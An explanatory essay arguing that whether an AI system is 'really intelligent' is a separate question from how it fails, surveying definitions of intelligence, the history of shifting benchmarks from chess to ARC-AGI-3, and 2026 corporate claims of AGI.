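# Whether an AI System Is "Really Intelligent" and How It Fails: Two Questions and Why Safety Needs Them Apart

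## What people are asking when they ask whether an AI system is intelligent

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as reading a scan, playing chess or proving a theorem. Some AI systems now outscore medical specialists on tests that specialists wrote, but they can also make mistakes that a specialist would be unlikely to make. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) asked the leading models of late 2025 questions about medical scans and other pictures without attaching the pictures. On average, the models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time, whereas a radiologist would ask for a missing scan.

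People have argued for decades over whether machines that pass tests of intelligence are really intelligent, and they have often raised the standard after a machine met it. A system can match or beat people at a task and still go wrong where people would not. This matters more for safety than whether the system is really intelligent, but the argument draws attention away from it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system therefore needs to assess separately what it can do and how it fails.

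### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Most of the systems in dispute today are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers rather than on rules programmers wrote. Developers adjust these numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word in a passage. They then train it further to answer questions, reason through problems or carry out tasks on a computer. Many models now take pictures as well as text.

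Predicting words sounds like a narrow skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it is a special one, because nobody can do it well without picking up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He made the case to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a label with several competing definitions, most of which refer to human-level ability across many tasks.)

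Researchers usually measure a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring them, to compare models with one another and sometimes with people. One current example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. The model has to work out both by trying things.

Every model takes such a test through a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, what information it retains between steps and which tools it can use. The choice of harness can affect the score a great deal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's own harness, which lets a model select notes to carry forward. With OpenAI's harness, the same model scored 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness,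 not the model*, credited the higher score to the software. That is too simple, since a harness solves nothing without a model, but the 37-point gap means that neither score measures the model alone.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, would test the whole system, including its tools. Their reasons are practical. Companies often keep the inner workings of their systems secret, the parts may be hard to separate, and people will use the whole system anyway. They admit that this approach, awkwardly, counts a model as more intelligent when someone improves its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

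### Five questions under one word

Someone who asks whether GPT-6 Astra is really intelligent may want to know whether it can do a certain task, does the task as people do, learns new tasks quickly, understands, or is conscious. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, and some answers are much more useful than others for predicting its mistakes.

**Can it do the task?** This question is about capability, meaning what a system can achieve on a stated task under stated conditions. Which of two systems is more capable can depend on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down by subject an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering,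 164 to 167.

A capability score gives a system's error rate and very little else. Suppose two systems each read 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly. One misses ten hairline fractures that most doctors would also miss. The other misses ten obvious breaks, all on films from one make of scanner. The systems have the same score but different failure patterns. A failure pattern describes which cases a system gets wrong, how badly and how consistently it gets them wrong, and which changes to the input lead to errors. A hospital could guard against the first system's mistakes by sending faint films to a second reader. With the second system, it would have no reason to double-check obvious breaks until somebody noticed that the missed ones came from the same make of scanner.

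Some failures also come from habit rather than lack of ability. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. A model may be able to detect that a scan is missing and still tend to carry on without it.

**Does it do the task as people do?** This question is about how a system arrives at its results, which shapes the cases it gets right and wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell machine from person, covers only outward familiarity, and only in conversation. An intelligence can also be inwardly unfamiliar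 in more than one way. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that another intelligence could differ from ours both in what it knows and in the distinctions it uses to organise that knowledge. More training data might repair a gap in knowledge, but a different way of sorting cases could be harder to spot, because the system might separate two scans that look alike to a doctor, using a distinction no doctor would make.

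Of the five questions, this one bears most directly on where a system will fail. A system that reaches the right answer by an unfamiliar method may also fail in unfamiliar places, and some of its mistakes will then be unhumanlike errors, which a person of comparable skill would rarely make. The person's skill must be comparable because a consultant would avoid many blunders that a first-year student makes, and those blunders are still humanlike. A different method does not guarantee different errors, since a blurred scan is hard to read by any method. Only experiments can settle how often different methods lead to different errors.

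**Does it learn new tasks quickly?** The essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* points out that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. In people the two nearly always go together, except in anterograde amnesia, where someone can keep great expertise but form no new memories. AI developers routinely separate them by training a system first and releasing it afterwards. As Burnell and colleagues note, many current systems learn only during training or from material in the current session. Speed of learning therefore bears on one important class of failures, those that occur when the world changes after training, for example when there is a new disease or a new scanner.

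**Does it understand?** People mean so many things by this that the answer rarely predicts anything until someone turns the question into a test. If a model understands a scan, a different scan should produce a different answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on medical models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, for instance by swapping the image while keeping the question the same. The question is then about how the model fails, and it can be stated without the word "understand".

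Whether a system is conscious is a further question, though some people now include consciousness in what they mean by AGI. A hospital that knew the answer would still not know which scans the system will misread.

### Four definitions of intelligence

Researchers who define intelligence usually pick one or two of these questions and build on them.

*Achieving goals in many environments.* Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot, and they wrote it as a formula:

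Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes μ. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. A chess program that beats every grandmaster gets a low value, because it succeeds in one environment and fails nearly everywhere else. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula serves as an ideal.

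The measure does not depend on how the agent earns its rewards. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. The formula also adds an agent's results across environments into one number, so two agents can have the same Υ and fail in different environments.

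François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, argues that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than by the skills themselves (Chollet, 2019). This measure takes into account what the system's makers built in, how much practice it has had, and how different the new tasks are from that practice. A person who plays strong chess after a few hundred games has shown a general ability to learn. A program that needed millions of games may play better but have shown much less of that ability, because its developers could produce the skill by supplying enough training data. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

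*Human-level performance across tasks.* Most definitions of AGI use this standard, though they measure it differently. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could do most work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, gives each ten points, and defines AGI as a score of 100. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, an inability that in a person would be a neurological disorder.

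Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, but they would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education and report a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. They deliberately assess what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. OpenAI's definition is based on economic work and describes a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most of the jobs people pay for.

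*Human-like understanding.* Melanie Mitchell, who studies complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, tentatively proposed at a workshop that intelligence involves a model of oneself and one's surroundings that can be run forward to produce predictions and expectations (*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, 2021). She applied a related idea in a public debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell over whether AI threatens human existence. She argued that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple errand would lack common sense and so could not count as having superhuman intelligence. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones.

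The essay *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* argues that the two debaters misunderstood each other because they meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the power to steer events towards many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to understanding what people want and being helpful about it. If they had noticed this, they could have debated whether anyone might build a machine that has the power but not the helpfulness. The danger depends on that question, and agreeing on what "intelligent" means would not have answered it.

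### One system, several verdicts

The verdict depends on the definition, as an exercise by Aguilera Briones (2026) in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance, but not under Chollet's definition or psychometric ones like that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The result under an economic definition was undecided because there wasn't enough evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement.

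Part of it is also already outdated. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By December 2026 the winning entry had reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

People disagree about GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. When OpenAI released it in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Agüera y Arcas would say that AGI came years earlier, with the first models that could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet first. Chollet makes the same point about efficiency, and a high score on his own benchmark does not fully answer it. Whether Astra meets the economic definition is still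 an open question. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's benchmark of paid professional work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra had surpassed human performance on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. It did so partly by writing itself compact symbolic descriptions of each environment, a method he had urged the field to use for years. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he still did not accept the result as proof of AGI. He considered the key question to be how robust the new ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He was also less sure of what the system could and could not do because outsiders knew little about how it worked.

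## How the standard for machine intelligence has moved

Other experts before Marcus had admired what a machine did and still refused to call it intelligent. People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency researchers call the AI effect. Its best-known statements are decades old, and at least one is usually misquoted.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described the pattern in *Machines Who Think* (1979). Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics would reply that "that's not thinking". The same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a shorter version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, quoting the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later corrected the quotation to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done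 yet", which he had said around 1970. He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and who must therefore find another name for anything a machine or an animal can do, whereas Hofstadter's wording sounds like a joke about a research field that never gets credit.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, reputedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. The usual citations lead to tributes colleagues wrote after he died in 2011, so the complaint may well be his, but the exact words are uncertain.

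The evidence for the AI effect is mostly anecdotal. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better. He may be right, but nobody asked people in 1995. Other evidence pairs quotations from two experts, one saying that a task needs real thought and the other saying, after a machine has done it, that it never did. Because the quotations come from different people, they don't show that either expert changed their mind. Showing that a standard moved requires comparing what the same people, or at least the same field, said before and after.

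### Chess and Go

Chess is the best-documented example. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted that a machine that played chess well would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow their idea of thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, went further in 1958 and suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry.

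IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and could do nothing else. In February 1996 it took a game from the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Hofstadter had already told the New York Times after the first match that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. His change of mind is one of the clearest examples of the AI effect, which he helped make famous. In 1997 McCarthy criticised AI researchers' methods. He thought they should have used chess as geneticists used the fruit fly, but had instead acted like geneticists breeding flies to race.

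Attention turned to Go, which has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. The reporter added that a win over a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and from playing itself.

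Ten years later, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which launched the benchmark of that name, listed Go among the tasks on which "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts" had allowed AI to claim superhuman performance. This understates what AlphaGo did, because a game of Go soon reaches positions that nobody has played before, and a program cannot win by looking them up.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a way to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any human player, in more than 97% of games. Their method lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until too late, though a person of modest skill would notice it. Someone deciding whether to rely on KataGo would learn more from this weakness than from deciding whether Go takes intelligence.

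### The Turing test and professional exams

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 because he found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman summarizes the test as defining a machine as intelligent if people can't tell it from a person in conversation. Turing was more careful, offering the test as a replacement for the question and allowing that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail. He expected that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

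Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the Turing test in five-minute text conversations, with each judge talking to both a person and a machine. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges identified it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, 23% of the time.

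Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, and Scientific American noted that the result barely made the news. In September 2026, Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that machines had passed that point long ago, and proposed that AGI should be connected in some way to ongoing learning. ELIZA, a few pages of 1960s code, fooled nearly a quarter of judges, which gives some support to the people who were unimpressed, because it shows that the test depends a good deal on who is judging.

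Professional and academic exams served as a standard for a shorter time. In 2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam without specific training for it. He said this would be a true breakthrough and expected it to take two or three years. GPT-4 got the top mark within months, and Brockman still recalls that as one of the things that made the technology feel real to him. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. Martínez (2024) found that the comparison group for that figure included many people who had already failed the exam at least once. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates.

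Even a score in the top tenth would not have meant the same thing for a model as for a person. A bar exam samples legal knowledge and reasoning. It does not test whether the candidate would notice that a client's contract is missing a page, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam would notice. Examiners can leave such basic abilities untested in people, but they have no grounds for assuming that a machine has them.

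### ARC-AGI-3 from launch to saturation

The ARC benchmarks are the most recent case, and the organisers wrote down much of what they expected. In ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. No model beat the human baseline until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved around 80% of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and the leading models took about a year to approach human level.

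For ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which it keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses among a few possible actions and gets no instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels, which are harder, count for more. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower.

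The next month the foundation published its data on human players in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. "We do not yet have AGI," it wrote, and called the dataset "the receipt". It also changed the scoring baseline from the second-best person on each level to the median player among those who finished the level. This made the test slightly easier, raising the scores of people and machines alike by about half a percentage point.

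The scores then rose much faster than on either earlier version. The table combines figures from the launch paper, the foundation's September post on GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (foundation's harness), 99.9% (OpenAI's harness) |
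| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Only the leading models have saturated the benchmark. Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

Which of Astra's two September scores counts depends on a rule that ARC Prize has revised. At launch, the foundation planned to report official scores with no harness, reasoning that a future AGI would not need outside help built for a particular task. In September it began reporting scores under two harnesses, its own minimal one and the one the model's developer provides. The new rule is looser but doesn't contradict the original reasoning, since OpenAI's harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, which would help with any long task. The foundation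 still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness, and by that standard 62.7% falls short.

Before the launch, the foundation's staff also expected, incorrectly, that even an AI that could finish a game would still need far more exploratory moves than a person. They had designed the scoring around this comparison of efficiency, and in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from January, they looked forward to formally measuring it for the first time. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model either fails to work out a game or works it out and then plays about as efficiently as people do.

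Astra used few moves but a lot of money. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In the launch paper, the foundation considered several resources that a test might count, including time and computation, and chose actions. If it had chosen cost, the guess would have been correct. Switching to cost now to deny Astra the result would clearly be moving the goalposts, since the foundation had fixed the measure in advance.

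### Announcing AGI without a test

While critics and benchmark designers were raising the standard, some companies were declaring that their machines had met it. Musser points out that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines to keep the two apart, whereas the leading labs now try to erase it. He also talked to Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI when most of the field thought talk of thinking machines was crazy. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

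At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it hadn't happened that way. The model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next one.

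A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). It was his second such declaration of the year, after one in March that pointed to the popularity of AI agents. In August he had told investors that the milestone was senseless because AGI already existed for certain tasks. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his financial interest, noting that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were about to come online. He could still be right, but that interest is a reason to ask how he measured AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

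OpenAI's charter has included the economic definition since 2018. Brockman could have argued that Astra met it, but he would have needed evidence about paid jobs. The company's launch figures, which AGI Society lists, include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without scores from people doing the same tasks, these figures can't establish whether Astra met the definition.

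For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights under a contract with OpenAI were set to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so somebody had to decide when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and took a licence to its "pre-AGI technologies". In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. A company could in principle earn that much from a rather narrow product, so meeting the threshold would show little about what a system can do.

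Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The two companies then agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration, but the panel never had to rule. In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

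Brockman welcomed the AGI era about four months later. Declaring AGI would once have put Microsoft's rights in question, and later the declaration would have gone before a panel, but by then it had no contractual consequences and nobody had to verify it. The timing doesn't show that he had been waiting for the clause to end.

### When a change of standard is fair

Tests of machine intelligence are proxies, and replacing a bad one is a correction. A school is likewise right to change the word list for a spelling test when it finds that pupils are passing by memorising it. The charge of moving the goalposts is fair when people change the standard only to avoid concluding that a machine is intelligent.

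In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 separates the two cases with an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept adding small corrections to their models to fit known observations, but these corrections predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, followers of Newton proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and an observer found Neptune there. On this view, a new standard for intelligence is legitimate if it comes with a positive theory and new predictions. In May 2026, when scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still close to zero, gus1365199 judged that the ARC series qualified and that a fourth version would too.

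Lakatos's distinction is hard to apply when someone first proposes a new test, because predictions take time to succeed or fail. Three simpler checks can be made from the record alone: whether anyone called the old test sufficient before a machine passed it, whether observed failures motivated the new test, and whether people would pass the new test.

The move from chess to Go as a standard was only partly justified. Newell, Shaw and Simon had come close to saying that success at chess would be sufficient for intelligence, and Hofstadter had said outright that beating top players would take general intelligence, so the field should have admitted error when Deep Blue won, as Hofstadter did. Dropping chess was clearly justified, because the machine that beat Kasparov could not hold a conversation or even play checkers. The case for replacing it with Go was much weaker. Go might have exposed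 a limit of Deep Blue's search method, but almost nobody can beat a Go champion, so a machine's failure to do so could hardly show that it lacked something people have.

ARC-AGI-3 does better on the question of whether its makers had called the old test sufficient. ARC Prize said in September that it had made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". That sentence is not in the launch paper, where the foundation wrote that its leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, so a reader could fairly have expected a perfect score to mean more. But long before Astra, when o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that the benchmark "is not an acid test for AGI", a remark that *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites. In the same announcement he said that AGI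 will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, which is a demanding condition but one a machine could meet.

Observed failures motivated the new version, as they had the one before. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, each version addresses limitations that progress on the previous one revealed. Some of these limitations were faults in the test. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the foundation gave it puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or mentioning colours. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours in ARC's own code, so its training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles. High scores on the old format might therefore reflect training on similar puzzles. Inkling 2 Small later did well on the puzzles but hardly scored on the games,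 which suggests that the games require something the puzzles did not.

Whether people would pass ARC-AGI-3 depends on how passing is defined. The foundation describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. Its table for the 25 public games adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%, and the foundation made the private games harder. In one public game, only two of 14 people finished. To score 100%, a system must complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as the median person who finished that level, and few of the testers could have done that. So the test exposed a real gap in March, when people often succeeded and models almost never did. By November, the leading models had well surpassed ordinary human performance on it.

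The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Unless it keeps to tasks that ordinary people find easy, its tests will require machines to do things most people have never done. A test that Marcus proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage already does this. Success at eight of its ten tasks would count as strong evidence of general intelligence, and the two set that threshold in advance, which protects them from the charge of moving it. But three of the tasks are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and nobody could reach eight without doing at least one of them.

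## Why a verdict on intelligence does not say how a system will fail

Even a fair standard that everyone had agreed on in advance would produce only a verdict that a system is intelligent or that it isn't. People who want to use the system also need to know where it will go wrong. The argument for treating these as separate questions has six steps:

1. A verdict on intelligence either sums up a system's results over many tasks or describes how the system works or learns.
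2. Two systems can earn the same verdict and fail on different cases.
3. The verdict therefore does not say which cases a given system will get wrong.
4. People who rely on a system need to know which cases those are, so that they can guard against them.
5. Arguing over the verdict draws attention away from those cases.
6. Safety therefore requires studying failures separately.

Step 1 fits the definitions most researchers use. Legg and Hutter, like Hendrycks and colleagues, define intelligence by summing up results, while Chollet defines it by how a system learns. Step 2 needs only one pair of systems that share a verdict but fail differently, and Go nearly provides one. A professional player and KataGo both play superbly, but only KataGo loses to the trick of surrounding its ring of stones. They share a verdict on Go rather than on intelligence, but any verdict that sums up many results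 doesn't show where the bad ones occurred.

Step 3 is easy to overstate. Like a test score, a verdict on intelligence might indicate how often a system will fail, or which kinds of failure are more likely, without identifying the cases in which it will fail.

Step 4 has an exception. If a computer checks every line of a proof, a mathematician can safely take proofs from a model that is usually wrong, because the checker rejects the bad ones. Most work has no such checker. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes how he uses language models in his own mathematical research and finds that they still need considerable supervision. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, and notes that their errors are not independent.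 His routine would be the same whether or not the models were intelligent, but he would have to change it if they all began missing the same mistakes.

Step 5 is a claim about people's attention, so only studies of people can show how far it is true. But we can show by argument that some common ways of predicting failures from a verdict on intelligence don't work.

### Three ways to go wrong

A system that is not really intelligent may still fail in ways that ordinary tools do not. A kitchen scale that reads ten grams heavy does so for both flour and sugar, so its owner can measure the error once and allow for it. Language models are much less consistent. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, describes models that answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another that means the same to a person. They also summarise books that don't exist as confidently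 as books that do. Someone who tested a model like a scale, on a few cases with known answers, would probably miss these faults and approve it. A model can reasonably be called a tool, but so can a pacemaker, and nobody approves a pacemaker after a few quick checks.

Even if an AI system is really intelligent, it doesn't follow that it errs as a clever person does. Clever people get tired, forget details and overreach outside their speciality, and their colleagues know roughly when to double-check them and can infer one skill from another. Mitchell points out that this kind of inference doesn't work for current AI, which may do very well on one problem and fail on a similar one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes some models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person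 who could define it would. A correct definition is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when a teacher hears it from a pupil.

A third way to make the same mistake is to use a real failure as evidence in the dispute over intelligence. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis have carefully collected mistakes by language models that they take as signs of missing understanding. Such collections are useful to anyone who relies on the models, but they work as arguments only until a new model gets the examples right. The other side then posts the correct answers, and people stop discussing the failure, whether or not its cause remains.

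A system's performance can improve while the cause of its errors remains. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Later reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did much better, but their accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was as text. Evaluators who know this have a reason to keep checking new models wherever the right answer is an unlikely one, such as an unusual but correct drug dose, even after scores on the decoding task improve.

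### The linear model and strange intelligence

People are more likely to make the two bad inferences if they picture intelligence as a line, with simple machines at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model. They find it in the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects narrow AI to broaden until it is humanlike, and in the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes of machines matching first a human baseline and later humanity's combined intellect. Even forecasts that intelligence will grow exponentially assume a scale to measure it on.

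Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the human-level mark on the model's line is vague and that it shifts, as it did after chess. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and combine the results into a single number, but equally plausible weights would give a very different number. They also object that the mark is centred on humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and people would do badly in the deep sea or at sensing electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, but they deny that the tasks people happen to favour are the natural standard for everything else.

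A deeper objection is that a single scale of intelligence may not measure anything real. Seeing the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there's no obvious reason to group that ability with solving word puzzles. Language models already beat the human average on IQ tests, but few people conclude from this that they can do whatever a person with the same IQ can do. IQ scores may go along with broader abilities in people, but that doesn't show that they do in language models.

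Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of them. This resembles Legg and Hutter's definition but leaves out their weighted sum of performance across environments, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that every choice of weights is arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of savant systems, which far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. Schneider warns that anyone who expects to see AI that acts just like us before superintelligence arrives may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks as we do. That depends on what it has learned and on its basic design, including its speed,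 its shortcuts and how it checks itself for errors. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they think AI's is the strangest we have met, because AI has neither our evolutionary history nor our bodily needs. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes in a single domain, where it may show real insight but also make errors that few people would.

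Suppose an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. On the linear model, the system must be far below human level, since no person would make that mistake. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake on its own shows one blind spot. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody takes them as evidence that humans lack general intelligence, even though the mistakes might look silly to a creature immune to them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend the point to images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier, which may be responding consistently to features that people can't see. Likewise, a high IQ score shows that a system is good at IQ tests, but it doesn't justify assuming a broadly humanlike set of abilities.

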